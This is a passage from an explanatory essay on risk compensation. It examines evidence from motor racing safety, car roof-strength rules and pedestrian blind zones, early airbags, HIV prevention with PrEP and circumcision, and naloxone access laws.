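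In the twenty years after Earnhardt's death, no driver died in the three national series. The four deaths in 2000 and 2001 are not a fair baseline, because those years were unusually bad. But even if the normal rate had been only one death every five years, the chance of twenty years without one would have been about 2 per cent. In this case, therefore, both the averted deaths and the extra crashes can be seen in the record.

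The number of extra crashes for each life saved can be estimated roughly. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) counted 3,000 crashes in the five years after Earnhardt's death, or 600 a year. If the safety measures increased crashes by 3.6 per cent, the same as the increase in wrecked cars, they account for about 21 of those 600. If one driver would otherwise have died every two years, that is about 42 extra crashes for each life saved, and the driver walks away from nearly all of them.

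Sobel called this sort of exchange "a win-win situation", because fans enjoy accidents and fewer drivers get hurt. The teams may disagree, since they pay for the repairs. In a passage quoted under the blog post on Maness's work, Nesbit and Sobel suggest that the most profitable level of safety for teams might be lower than the best level for NASCAR as a whole.

### What else changed

Some of the extra accidents may have had nothing to do with drivers feeling safer. In May 1987 Bobby Allison's car went airborne at Talladega, tore down 100 feet of fencing at 210 mph and nearly reached the crowd. One spectator lost an eye to debris. NASCAR responded by requiring restrictor plates, which limit the air reaching the engine, at Talladega and Daytona, its two fastest tracks. The plates protected spectators by slowing the cars, but drivers blamed them for huge pile-ups, such as the one in October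 2001 that eliminated 16 of 43 cars at Talladega. Sobel and Nesbit's data include several seasons with plates, and the restraint Pope and Tollison studied became compulsory in the same year that ABC News reported that plates had led to more pile-ups.

The rules and rewards also changed. From 2003 NASCAR froze the running order as soon as a caution began, which ended the dangerous race back to the line. It also gave the first lapped driver his lap back, so a caution could now help a driver who was losing. According to Building Speed, the Chase, a championship play-off that began in 2004, pushed drivers to take more risks. A careful study can adjust for some of these changes, but several came within three or four years of the neck restraint, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the restraint.

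A new car design can cause accidents because drivers are not used to it. Cautions rose in 2022, the Next Gen car's first season, as drivers struggled to handle it. After 11 races in 2024, there had been 27 per cent fewer cautions than at the same point in 2022, according to Jayski's *Cautions down so far in 2024* (2024). A researcher who looked only at the first season could easily have attributed the rise to recklessness rather than unfamiliarity with the car.

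In Jayski's *Study* (2007), Nesbit predicted that the Car of Tomorrow would cause extra accidents while everyone learned to drive it, and that the crash rate would then settle at a higher level than before. The record of cautions does not support his prediction. NBC Sports (2022) counted 368 cautions in 2005, excluding planned ones, and only 166 in 2018, when all the safety equipment was still in place.

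Much of that fall has little to do with crashes, though. Building Speed's *Are NASCAR Caution Lengths Increasing?* (2021) reports almost 200 cautions for debris in 2005. That leaves roughly 170 for everything else, about the same as the total for 2018. So accidents probably fell by much less than the total number of cautions did, but there is no sign of a lasting rise.

These numbers don't rule out a small Peltzman effect. An increase of 3.6 per cent would be about six cautions a season, well within normal variation, and other changes could have outweighed it. Building Speed's *The Reason for Decreasing Cautions* (2012), for example, attributes the decline in cautions after 2005 to more experienced drivers. Compensation might also grow as memories of fatal crashes fade. By 2015 only eight full-time drivers had raced when drivers were still dying on the track, and Building Speed raised the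 concern that others had become too willing to wreck a rival on purpose.

### Formula One

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (Potter, 2011) is the only racing study to find something like a complete offset. Potter estimated that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset fraction of about 1. The drivers' estimated response was larger when Potter looked only at changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver.

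Formula One was far more dangerous then than NASCAR is now. GPToday's *FIA safety regulations supporting reckless driving?* puts a driver's chance of dying in the 1960s and 1970s at one in four over an eight-season career, or about 3.5 per cent a season. At that level death is a real prospect in every race, as it is in Evans's car packed with dynamite, so a driver has good reason to notice when the odds improve. This may be why the Formula One drivers responded more strongly than the stock-car drivers.

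However, the estimate must be rough. At 3.5 per cent a season, a field of twenty drivers would lose about eight in eleven seasons, so one or two more or fewer deaths would change the result considerably. North Georgia News' *MBA Economics Professor Publishes Research via ESPN* (2012), reporting on the same research, says that death rates dropped while accidents increased. Both descriptions could be true if "casualties" includes injuries, but in that case the safety changes saved lives and the offset for deaths was below 1.

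### Drivers with less to gain

Racing drivers differ from ordinary motorists most on one of Hedlund's four conditions for compensation, the motive to behave differently. A racing driver who brakes a little later may gain a place, and with it points and prize money, while a motorist who does the same gains little. Sobel grants that racing drivers are unlike ordinary motorists, but asks whether people would drive more carefully with no seat belt and a dagger pointing at their heart from the steering wheel. They surely would, but we can't infer from their response to an enormous danger how much faster people drive when a fairly safe car becomes slightly safer.

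A neck restraint makes a racing driver less likely to die in a crash, but crashing still wrecks his car and loses him the race. NASCAR made minor contact less damaging when it designed the Next Gen car, whose tougher body can touch a wall or another car without losing much performance. In NASCAR's *Stock reborn* (2021), an official hoped this would make the drivers "even more aggressive". The car's frame also had to survive constant contact without bending, and NASCAR engineers acknowledged that this made it harder to let the frame crumple in a serious crash to protect the driver. In 2022 their first priority was to make rear impacts less severe.

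Ordinary drivers have less to gain from taking risks than racing drivers, so they would probably offset less of a similar device's benefit than the 0.18 to 0.34 estimated for NASCAR. The Munich taxi drivers also had much less to win, yet they offset far more, probably because antilock brakes helped them at every corner and not only in a crash. A strong reward for risk seems to matter less when the device doesn't directly help drivers earn it.

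## Stronger car roofs, wider pillars and pedestrians

Drivers cannot feel how strong a car's roof is, just as they cannot feel the beams inside its doors, so the offset fraction for stronger roofs should be close to zero. But strengthening a roof can mean thickening the pillars that support it, and a thick pillar beside the windscreen can hide a pedestrian even from an attentive driver. This added risk to pedestrians is a side effect of the car's design rather than of a change in how people drive.

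### The 2009 roof rule

When a car rolls over, the roof can cave in on the people inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, tests for this by pressing a large steel plate down on one side of the roof, above the front seats. Under the old standard, the roof had to bear 1.5 times the car's weight before the plate moved five inches. In May 2009 NHTSA doubled the force to 3 times the weight for cars and lighter trucks. The new rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009), also requires the same roof to pass on one side and then the other. It covers heavier pickups and vans for the first time, though only at 1.5 times their weight. Carmakers had to start complying in September 2012.

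NHTSA counted 10,150 rollover deaths a year in the United States, but a stronger roof could have helped only a few of these people. The agency first excluded cases in which the roof was undamaged or had hit a fixed object such as a tree, which left 7,559 deaths. It then excluded people who had fallen out of the car as it rolled or had not worn a belt, which left 2,096. The roof had come down into the cabin in 1,444 of those cases, and in 957 it had injured the person's head, neck or face. For 667 people that was the single most serious injury. NHTSA expected the rule to save 135 of the 667 and to prevent 1,065 non-fatal injuries a year. It expected electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, to prevent at least 4,200 rollover deaths a year.

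The carmakers' trade association warned that requiring roofs to withstand more than 2.5 times the car's weight could cause some rollovers, because extra metal in the roof raises the centre of gravity and makes a car easier to tip over. Supporters of a stricter rule pointed to the Volvo XC90, an SUV that combined a very strong roof with light materials.

### From roof strength to pillar width

The rule sets the force a roof must bear and leaves the shape of the pillars to the carmaker. NHTSA expected companies to reinforce the pillars or use thicker steel in the roof or stronger materials. Reinforcement tends to take up space. A General Motors engineer told WardsAuto, a trade magazine, that a pillar needs a certain cross-section to stay stable under higher loads. Sloping windscreens add to the problem because a steeply slanted pillar has to be sturdier to hold up the roof.

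However, pillars had been growing long before 2012. By Toyota's own measure, they blocked more and more of the driver's view from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when sloping windscreens were in fashion. Other federal rules also made pillars bulkier. According to AutoTrader.ca's *Large forward blind spots could be contributing to pedestrian collisions* (2022), one rule requires trim that absorbs energy when a head strikes it, with an air gap behind it. Another rule, meant to keep people from being thrown through side windows, led carmakers to fit curtain airbags, which they sometimes pack behind the same trim.

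Many new cars already met the roof rule before it took effect, and some have stronger roofs than the law demands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, gives its top roof rating only to cars whose roofs can bear 4 times the car's weight (NHTSA, 2010). A carmaker that wants this rating may build thicker pillars than it would need to meet the rule.

### How a pillar hides someone during a left turn

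An American driver sits close to the left pillar. On a straight road, he looks between the pillars and can see a pedestrian ahead from far away. When he turns left, he has to look towards the road he is entering, and the pillar is in the way. If it spans 8 degrees of his view, it hides a strip about 1.4 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, easily enough to cover a person. The pillar turns with the car, so it can keep hiding someone who is walking across the road.

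Matthew Reed of the University of Michigan studied 1,138 turns that 87 people made in a fleet of identical test cars. WardsAuto reports that in left turns, the pillar most often hid the spot just left of the car's path as the car entered the new road. A pedestrian standing there would be out of sight for a substantial part of a typical turn.

Drivers can lean forward to look round a pillar. Reed said he found it difficult to see the effect of blocked views in crash data because people adapt so well and differ so much in how and where they drive. If so, drivers' adaptation reduces the harm from blocked views.

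### Blind zones in crash records

In *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles* (2025), Hu and Cicchino of the IIHS looked for that harm with better measurements. They photographed the view from the driver's seat of 168 vehicle designs, at the eye level of a man of average height, and mapped the ground he could not see. For left turns, they measured how much was hidden within a quarter circle extending 18 metres from the car's front left corner. They classed a blind zone as small if it covered up to 20 per cent of this area, medium if it covered 20 to 30 per cent, and large if it covered more than 30 per cent. The blind zone includes ground hidden by the mirrors and bonnet as well as by the pillars.

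They then matched the designs to police reports of crashes in seven states from 2017 to 2021, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian aged 16 or over. The vehicle was turning left in 1,539 of the crashes and going straight in 2,954. The odds that the vehicle was turning left rather than going straight were 70 per cent higher for vehicles with large blind zones than for those with small ones, and 59 per cent higher for those with medium blind zones. In the journal version, Hu and Cicchino (2026) revised these figures to 75 and 62 per cent.

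The crashes in which vehicles were going straight show roughly how often each kind of vehicle meets pedestrians. Without them, a car that sells well in crowded cities would look dangerous because it passes more people. Suppose that for every 100 pedestrians they hit while going straight, cars with small blind zones hit 40 while turning left and cars with large blind zones hit 68. The odds that a crash happened during a left turn rather than while going straight are then 70 per cent higher for cars with large blind zones.

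But the odds would also rise if cars with large blind zones were unusually good at avoiding people on straight roads. If they hit only 59 people there, 40 left-turn crashes would give the same 68 per 100. These cars might also spend more time turning left at busy junctions. Hu and Cicchino adjusted for speed limits, weather, light, urban or rural location, and the age and sex of driver and pedestrian, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison also doesn't measure how likely any car is to hit someone in a year of driving.

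The results for right turns make the blind-zone explanation more believable. Hu and Cicchino found no significant association between blind-zone size and right-turn crashes, and they cite a simulation in which crossing pedestrians were hardly ever in the blind zone of a car turning right. If cars with large blind zones had worse drivers or turned more often at busy crossings, they would probably have more right-turn crashes too. On the other hand, the odds of a left-turn crash were only slightly higher for large blind zones than for medium ones. Most of the difference was between medium and small blind zones, and fewer than a quarter of the vehicles had small ones.

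The evidence on the pillar itself is weaker. Each extra degree of pillar width at the driver's eye level increased the driver-side blind zone by about 0.4 percentage points for an average man, but reduced it by about 0.2 points for a small woman. A wider pillar cannot improve anyone's view, so the reduction probably arises because many pillars broaden towards the base, which makes their width at one height a poor guide to how much they hide. Higher bonnets and wider mirrors enlarged the blind zone for both drivers.

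### What the carmakers said

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked five carmakers about windscreen pillars for its report *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026). All five said that the pillars can create blind zones. Four said that pillars had grown along with vehicles, because a larger vehicle needs larger pillars to meet federal crash rules. One manufacturer named the roof rule as an example of such a rule.

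Carmakers have an interest in blaming regulators for an unpopular design, but their explanation fits the way the roof test works. The required force rises with the vehicle's weight, so the roof of a 3,000-pound car must bear 9,000 pounds and that of a 4,000-pound car 12,000. Part of the growth in pillars therefore comes from buyers choosing heavier vehicles, which need stronger roofs.

One of the five companies used new high-strength materials to keep its pillars relatively narrow as its vehicles grew. Another put a small window between the pillar and the side mirror. Carmakers can therefore build a strong roof without hiding more of the road.

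GAO also found that, in fatal pedestrian crashes at junctions, the odds that the vehicle was turning rather than going straight were 2.4 times as high for SUVs and vans as for cars, and 5 times as high for pickups. Blind zones probably explain only part of this. GAO did not measure what drivers could see, and Hu and Cicchino's estimates imply that the difference in view raises the odds of a left-turn crash by only 18 per cent for a typical SUV and 47 per cent for a typical pickup. GAO also counted only deaths. Turning vehicles move slowly, and at that speed a tall, blunt pickup may kill a pedestrian whom a lower car would only injure. Turns would then make up a larger share of pickups' fatal crashes even if both drivers saw equally well.

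### Does the side effect cancel the benefit?

American drivers killed 7,314 pedestrians in 2023, 78 per cent more than in 2009. A rise of about 1.8 per cent from the 2023 figure would offset the 135 lives that NHTSA expected to save. But most pedestrians die in crashes that a pillar could not cause, so deaths in the remaining crashes would have to rise by a larger percentage.

GAO counted 1,284 pedestrians killed by vehicles turning left at junctions from 2016 to 2023, or about 160 a year. The roof rule would have to cause 135 of those 160 yearly deaths to cancel its benefit. The count omits some deaths, such as those in crashes involving more than one vehicle, and includes deaths caused by large trucks, which the rule does not cover.

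Suppose next that every vehicle had gone from a small blind zone to a large one, and that this had raised left-turn deaths by 70 per cent, the same as the odds of a crash. Larger blind zones would then account for about 66 of the 160 deaths a year, because there would have been about 94 without them. Even in this worst case, the added deaths are only about half of 135.

The roof rule can be responsible for only some of the 66 deaths a year. IIHS reports that the driver's forward view within 10 metres shrank by as much as 58 per cent in six best-selling models between 1997 and 2023, but carmakers did not have to comply with the rule until 15 years into that period. At 0.4 points per degree, a pillar would have to widen by about 24 degrees to add ten points to the blind zone, and the whole view between the pillars averages only 88 degrees. The pillar may matter somewhat more than this suggests,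 because one that widens inwards also narrows the view through the windscreen. Hu and Cicchino found 51 per cent higher odds of a left-turn crash for the narrowest views than for the widest. Still, attributing a fifth of the 66 deaths to the rule seems generous. The engineering estimate should have subtracted those roughly 13 deaths a year, which would still leave 122 lives saved on balance.

The estimate of lives saved is uncertain too. In 2005 NHTSA expected a weaker version of the rule, which would have required roofs to withstand 2.5 times the car's weight on one side only, to save between 13 and 44 lives a year. If the true number were at the bottom of that range, 13 extra pedestrian deaths a year would cancel the benefit. NHTSA later had more years of crash data and found a clearer link between roof damage and injury, so 135 is the better figure for the final rule, but it is still a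 forecast.

The balance looks worse for injuries. Drivers injured about 67,000 pedestrians in 2023, and left turns made up about 30 per cent of the crashes that Hu and Cicchino studied. If left turns cause the same share of all pedestrian injuries, they injure about 20,000 pedestrians a year. The same calculation as before then gives about 1,650 extra injuries from the roof rule, more than the 1,065 it was meant to prevent. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, since most vehicles never had small blind zones, and being hit by a slow car is often less serious than being hurt by a collapsing roof. But a measure that clearly reduces deaths could still cause nearly as many everyday injuries as it prevents.

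### Early airbags

The deaths that early airbags caused were much easier to identify. An airbag has to fill before the person reaches it, so it inflates with great force and hits anyone already close to it. The journal paper *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes* lists the main victims as infants in rear-facing seats, older children without belts, and short drivers who sat too close to the wheel. It notes that they died or were seriously injured in low-speed crashes that would not otherwise have hurt them badly.

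NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people by late 1996, but the number of people they killed kept rising as airbags became common. NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* lists 296 confirmed deaths by the start of 2009: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. These counts cover only minor and moderate crashes, which Kindelberger defines as those in which the car's speed changed by no more than 24 mph, so they would miss anyone an airbag killed in a more violent crash.

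Part of the trouble came from the test, in which carmakers had to show that their airbags would protect an adult without a seat belt when the car hit a barrier. This required a very forceful bag. NHTSA then let carmakers use a gentler sled test, and they redesigned the bags. In frontal crashes, children up to 12 in the front seat were 45 per cent less likely to die with the redesigned bags than with the first generation. Deaths that the bags themselves caused in low-speed crashes fell by 83 per cent. The risk for drivers and for passengers aged 13 or over did not change significantly, so the extra force had apparently done little to protect adults.

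NHTSA confirmed two airbag deaths in 2007 and one in 2008, and then stopped publishing routine counts. The airbag redesign only partly explains these low numbers, because parents had also moved children to the back seat.

A gentler or more selective airbag could fail to protect someone who needs it. The same journal paper cites an NHTSA estimate that 360 of the people who died between 2001 and 2006 in crashes where the front airbags did not open would have benefited from them. The estimate does not show how many of those airbags would have opened under the older design, but it is a reason to check remedies for side effects.

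### Redesigning the pillar

Some carmakers have already made pillars narrower without weakening the roof. Honda used stronger steel to make the pillars of the 2012 Civic 9 per cent smaller, and the car kept the top IIHS rating for roof strength, according to WardsAuto. Chrysler said outward visibility had improved by about 15 per cent in two of its saloons, which also earned the top rating. Padding is harder to remove. The padding is especially important for people who do not wear seat belts. Protecting them makes pillars bulkier, as it once made airbags more forceful.

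IIHS's *Vehicles with Big Blind Zones Spell Danger to Pedestrians during Left Turns* suggests other remedies that don't change the pillar, namely side-view cameras, and traffic lights that let pedestrians start crossing a few seconds before cars may turn. Hu and Cicchino point out that existing automatic braking systems have not reduced crashes between turning vehicles and pedestrians.

Regulators face less pressure to act on pillars than they did on airbags. Investigators could examine a low-speed crash and conclude that the airbag had killed a child. When a driver turns left into a pedestrian, the crash looks like ordinary inattention, and the pillar's role becomes apparent only when researchers compare thousands of crashes.

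GAO recommended that the US Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, find a way to measure what drivers can see, and then analyse and address the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. The department accepted the first recommendation and expects to finish its current research on methods in 2027. It rejected the second, arguing that GAO had assumed the effect of poor visibility was large enough to measure and could be isolated with the available data. GAO replied that the analysis was meant to test those assumptions.

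## Medicines that prevent HIV infection and overdose death

A man who takes a tablet to avoid HIV knows that he is protected, unlike a driver whose car has a stronger roof. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine for people who do not have HIV, usually a daily tablet that combines two antiviral drugs. It does not prevent chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis, so users who stop using condoms may catch more of these bacterial infections. Naloxone reverses an overdose of heroin, fentanyl or another opioid by restoring the person's breathing. Some economists have argued that people take more drugs, or more dangerous ones, when they expect someone to revive them.

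In the dispute over PrEP, HIV is the catastrophic harm for an individual because treatment lasts for life. Bacterial sexually transmitted infections are the everyday harm because antibiotics usually cure them. In the dispute over naloxone, any extra overdoses caused by risk compensation could be fatal, which would reduce the number of lives the drug saves.

### Why blinded trials cannot show compensation

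In the first PrEP trials, some participants took the drug, others took a placebo, and nobody knew who had which. The two groups should then behave alike, so any difference in HIV infections comes from the drug. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* that one purpose of the placebo was to keep risk compensation from affecting the results.

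Those trials found no sign of compensation, but they were unlikely to find any. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out that participants did not know whether they were taking PrEP or whether it worked, so they had little reason to change their behaviour. In an open-label trial, everyone knows who is taking the drug. If participants are still randomly assigned to start it earlier or later, the difference in HIV infection rates between the groups reflects the drug's biological effect, any missed tablets and any change in behaviour.

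A blinded trial and an open-label trial could together provide the two numbers needed to calculate the offset fraction. The blinded trial estimates the gain with behaviour unchanged, and the open-label trial measures the actual gain.

### The PROUD trial

McCormack and colleagues ran an open-label trial at 13 sexual health clinics in England. They randomly assigned 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom to start PrEP either immediately or after a year. Three men in the first group and 20 in the second caught HIV, which is 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 men per year. The difference was so large that the trial's steering committee decided to offer everyone PrEP early.

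That is a reduction of 86 per cent, more than any placebo-controlled trial had found. On these figures, the offset fraction for HIV is negative, probably because people take a tablet more faithfully when they know it is not a placebo. This better adherence could hide a little compensation, but the three infections in the PrEP group do not seem to result from compensation. One man had probably caught HIV before he started, and the other two had apparently stopped taking the tablets.

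Only a very large change in behaviour could cancel this benefit, as with the neck restraint in motor racing. If a measure removes a share *p* of the risk from each exposure, the total risk returns to its old level when people have 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as many exposures. With 86 per cent protection, men on PrEP would need about seven times as many exposures to HIV as before to return to their old risk.

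Some men took more risks. After a year, 21 per cent of those who had started the medicine at once reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous three months, against 12 per cent of those still waiting for it. The total number of partners did not differ significantly between the two groups. These figures are rough because only about three quarters of the men returned the questionnaire.

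Clinics diagnosed at least one bacterial infection in 57 per cent of the men on PrEP and 50 per cent of the others. But the men on PrEP visited more often to collect tablets, and averaged 4.2 rounds of tests against 3.6. After McCormack and colleagues adjusted for the extra testing, the odds of an infection were 7 per cent higher in the PrEP group, with a margin of error from 22 per cent lower to 46 per cent higher. For rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia, the best sign of receptive sex without a condom, the odds were equal. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate rise.

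### More tests find more infections

Chlamydia and gonorrhoea often cause no symptoms, so clinics find many cases only through testing. Suppose a group of men catches 40 such infections a year, spread evenly over the months, and each infection clears up by itself after six months. A single yearly test finds only those from the previous six months, about 20. A test every three months finds all 40, so the number of recorded cases doubles even though the men's behaviour hasn't changed.

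PrEP programmes usually require a test for sexually transmitted infections every three months, which can reveal infections that would otherwise be missed. In the Australian state of Victoria, more than 4,000 people, nearly all gay or bisexual men, joined a PrEP programme between 2016 and 2018. Among the 1,378 with earlier test results, diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 69.5 per 100 people a year before enrolment to 98.4 afterwards, an increase of 41 per cent. After researchers adjusted for how often each person was tested, the increase was 12 per cent, with a confidence interval of 2 to 23 per cent.

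Some of these people had already been taking PrEP before they enrolled. Among the 837 who had not, diagnoses rose by 71 per cent, or by 21 per cent after adjusting for testing. This is the best evidence that PrEP users catch somewhat more infections, though there was no comparison group without PrEP. The adjustment could also have removed part of a real increase, because men with more partners have more reason to worry and may ask for more tests.

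Participants also differed widely from the average. Of the 2,981 participants followed, about half had no infection during the study, and a quarter had three quarters of all the infections.

### Infections were already rising

McManus, Grulich and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Trends in Rates of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, also looked at the years before PrEP. They followed 2,404 men in New South Wales who had been tested at least twice in the year before they started PrEP. On average, 19.5 per cent of the men tested positive for chlamydia or gonorrhoea in each quarter before PrEP and 22.9 per cent afterwards. But the rate had already been rising by 8 per cent a quarter before the men started PrEP, and it levelled off afterwards, so the higher average alone is not good evidence of risk compensation.

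PrEP may not have caused this. A recent rectal infection or syphilis could qualify a man for the programme, so some men joined when their infections were at a peak. When McManus and colleagues left out infections from the 90 days around enrolment, the change in trend was no longer statistically significant, and rectal gonorrhoea jumped by 46 per cent when PrEP began. Their data give good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, but they don't rule out some risk compensation.

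Many people already have a sexually transmitted infection when they start pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) against HIV. Ong, Baggaley and colleagues (2019) pooled results from around the world in *Global Epidemiologic Characteristics of Sexually Transmitted Infections Among Individuals Using Preexposure Prophylaxis* and found that 23.9 per cent had chlamydia, gonorrhoea or early syphilis at that point. A high rate of these infections among PrEP users is therefore weak evidence that PrEP caused it.

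### Fewer condoms, but not many more infections

Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection*, reviewed 17 open-label studies and deliberately excluded blinded ones. Eight of the studies, with 4,388 participants, had comparable infection data. The odds of any bacterial infection were 24 per cent higher on PrEP, just short of statistical significance, and the odds of rectal chlamydia were 59 per cent higher. Most of the studies compared the same people before and during PrEP use, so both of the errors just described could affect their results.

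The increase was larger, at 47 per cent, in studies that finished collecting data in 2016 or later. Traeger and colleagues think men had come to trust PrEP more by then. That would fit Hedlund's first condition, since people must believe that a measure protects them before they take more risks in response to it.

None of the studies found a significant increase in the share of men who had any sex without a condom. Most participants had not used condoms every time before PrEP, so this share had little room to rise. Some men did use condoms less often. At a clinic in Seattle, the share who never used condoms rose from 10 to 24 per cent within nine months. Of the 188 men asked in San Francisco, 41 per cent were using condoms less and 3 per cent were using them more. But in an early study across six countries, receptive sex without a condom became less common among both men who took PrEP and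 those who did not.

Condom use fell clearly, but infections rose only modestly. One reason may be that gonorrhoea also spreads through oral sex, for which gay men rarely use condoms. Frequent testing may also have limited the rise, because a man who gets treatment within weeks has less time to infect someone else. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* followed 1,017 men, most of them taking PrEP, for up to a year with tests every three months. New cases of chlamydia fell by 24 per cent and new cases of gonorrhoea by 26 per cent.

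Comparisons between PrEP users and non-users have the same selection problem as studies of early airbag buyers. In that last study, 35 per cent of PrEP users had rectal chlamydia, compared with 21 per cent of non-users, but men who expect to take more risks have more reason to ask for PrEP. *HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis was associated with no impact on sexually transmitted infection*, a German comparison at a single point in time, found infections 10 per cent higher among users after adjustment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members* found that men had 79 per cent fewer infections while taking PrEP than while not taking it. PrEP has no effect on bacteria, so it is unlikely to have caused that difference. Perhaps many of the men asked for PrEP because they had caught an infection, which would then be counted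 in the period before they started.

### How many infections for each case of HIV

New users in Victoria had 94.2 bacterial infections per 100 people a year. If the adjusted 21 per cent rise is taken at face value, about 16 of those infections were due to the rise. In the English trial, PrEP prevented 7.8 HIV infections per 100 men a year. Combining the two results gives about two extra bacterial infections for each HIV infection prevented.

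However, the men in the English trial were at exceptionally high risk of HIV. McCormack and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.34 HIV infections per 100 men a year among all gay and bisexual men who attended English sexual health clinics in 2012. Preventing 86 per cent of those would avert 1.15 infections, and the ratio becomes about 14 extra curable infections for each HIV infection averted. Fourteen curable infections still seem a smaller harm than one that needs treatment for life. But the balance would get worse if people at much lower risk took PrEP. Some of the extra infections also occur in partners who don't take it.

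There is no sign of a large offset for HIV itself. New South Wales gave PrEP to almost 10,000 men in about two years, and McManus and colleagues report that recent HIV infections among gay and bisexual men in the state fell by 32 per cent after the programme's rapid start. Better treatment of people who already had HIV contributed to the fall.

Doctors can now also prevent many bacterial sexually transmitted infections. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) described early results for the antibiotic doxycycline as promising but unconfirmed. In a later trial in San Francisco and Seattle, taking a dose within three days of sex without a condom reduced bacterial infections by about two thirds (Luetkemeyer and colleagues, 2023). Traeger and others (2025) found that after PrEP users at a large Californian health provider began taking doxycycline, positive tests for chlamydia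 and syphilis fell by about four fifths, but positive tests for gonorrhoea fell by only about an eighth.

Doxycycline could reduce the bacterial infections that spread when people on PrEP use condoms less, even if they don't return to condoms. But wide use of an antibiotic encourages resistant bacteria. Like an engineering side effect, this harm would come from the measure itself rather than from people taking more risks.

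### Circumcision, where little changed

Male circumcision protects men less than PrEP does. In trials in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, it cut their risk of catching HIV from women by about 60 per cent. By the same formula as before, a circumcised man would lose this benefit if he had two and a half times as many exposures, compared with seven times as many for a man on PrEP. Risk compensation was therefore a more serious threat to circumcision programmes.

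Risk compensation mostly did not appear after voluntary medical male circumcision. Men in the trials knew whether they had been circumcised, so these trials, unlike the placebo trials of PrEP, could have revealed a change in behaviour. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* (Bershteyn, Mudimu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a pooled analysis of trials and cohort studies found no risk compensation for at least two years after the operation. However, a few studies found possible signs of riskier behaviour, and in one case men had more partners but also used condoms more. Researchers know less about women, some of whom may use condoms less because they believe that a circumcised partner is safe.

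Participants in the trials received intensive health education, which may have limited risk compensation. The men also had less reason than PrEP users to change their behavior. A man who knows that circumcision only partly reduces his risk of HIV still needs condoms to prevent it, whereas PrEP can replace condoms for that purpose.

Experts from the UN's AIDS programme, the World Health Organization and a South African modelling centre reviewed six mathematical models in *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* (2009). The models predicted that where HIV was common, every 5 to 15 operations would prevent one infection over ten years. Risk compensation by circumcised men and their partners made little difference to this result, but much of the benefit disappeared if all adults, including uncircumcised men, took more risks.

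*Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* (Gray, Vallely and colleagues, 2014) quantifies the difference. About 45 per cent of men there have a traditional cut that leaves the foreskin in place and may protect them slightly. The table shows the model's predictions by 2032 if 30 per cent of the men without any cut undergo circumcision. "Points" are percentage points.

| Change in condom use | HIV infections prevented | Offset fraction |
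|---|---|---|
| None | 11,200 | 0 |
| Newly circumcised men use condoms 10 points less | 10,300 | 0.08 |
| Newly circumcised men use condoms 30 points less | 8,330 | 0.26 |
| Men with traditional cuts use condoms 10 points less | −4,120 | 1.37 |

In the last row, men who have gained no new protection hear that circumcision protects against HIV and assume that their own cut does too, and the programme backfires. The figures are averages over simulations whose results varied widely, and Gray and colleagues doubt that compensation would cancel the benefit in reality. In a survey in Papua New Guinea, condom use at last sex was 35 per cent among circumcised men, 32 per cent among men with a traditional cut and 33 per cent among men with neither.

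PrEP could also lead men who do not take it to stop using condoms, because HIV seems less of a threat. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite an argument that researchers should watch for such optimism in the wider community. In the work they describe, HIV infections still fell because enough men were taking PrEP consistently.

### Naloxone and the moral-hazard claim

Naloxone works only if someone has it at hand during an overdose. Most American states therefore passed naloxone access laws in the 2000s and 2010s, which made it easier for pharmacies to supply the drug and legally protected people who prescribe or use it. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared states before and after these laws in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018). "Moral hazard" means taking more risk because something will soften the consequences. Doleac and Mukherjee found that the laws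 led to more opioid-related emergency visits and more theft, with no overall fall in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 per cent.

Doleac and Mukherjee described two ways in which naloxone could increase drug use. People might take more risks because an overdose is less likely to kill them, which is risk compensation. People whom naloxone saves might also continue to use drugs. This second effect requires no change in behaviour, and counting it as an offset to naloxone's benefits would treat survival as part of the harm.

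A rise in emergency visits is also ambiguous, because it can mean either more drug use or more survivors. Imagine 100 overdoses in which 20 people die at home and 80 reach hospital. If friends with naloxone revive 10 of the 20 and call ambulances, hospitals see 90 patients instead of 80, although the number of overdoses is the same. A fall in deaths would be clear evidence that the laws work.

Other researchers have found that deaths fell. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* reports that studies of whole populations linked the laws to 9 to 14 per cent fewer overdose deaths. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* examined orders that let pharmacists supply naloxone without individual prescriptions. Its results supported these orders and agreed with earlier work that found no moral hazard. A systematic review by Tse and colleagues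 (2022) found no evidence that supplying people with naloxone increased their drug use. But such studies usually follow people who volunteered for training, so they can't show how a law affects everyone else.

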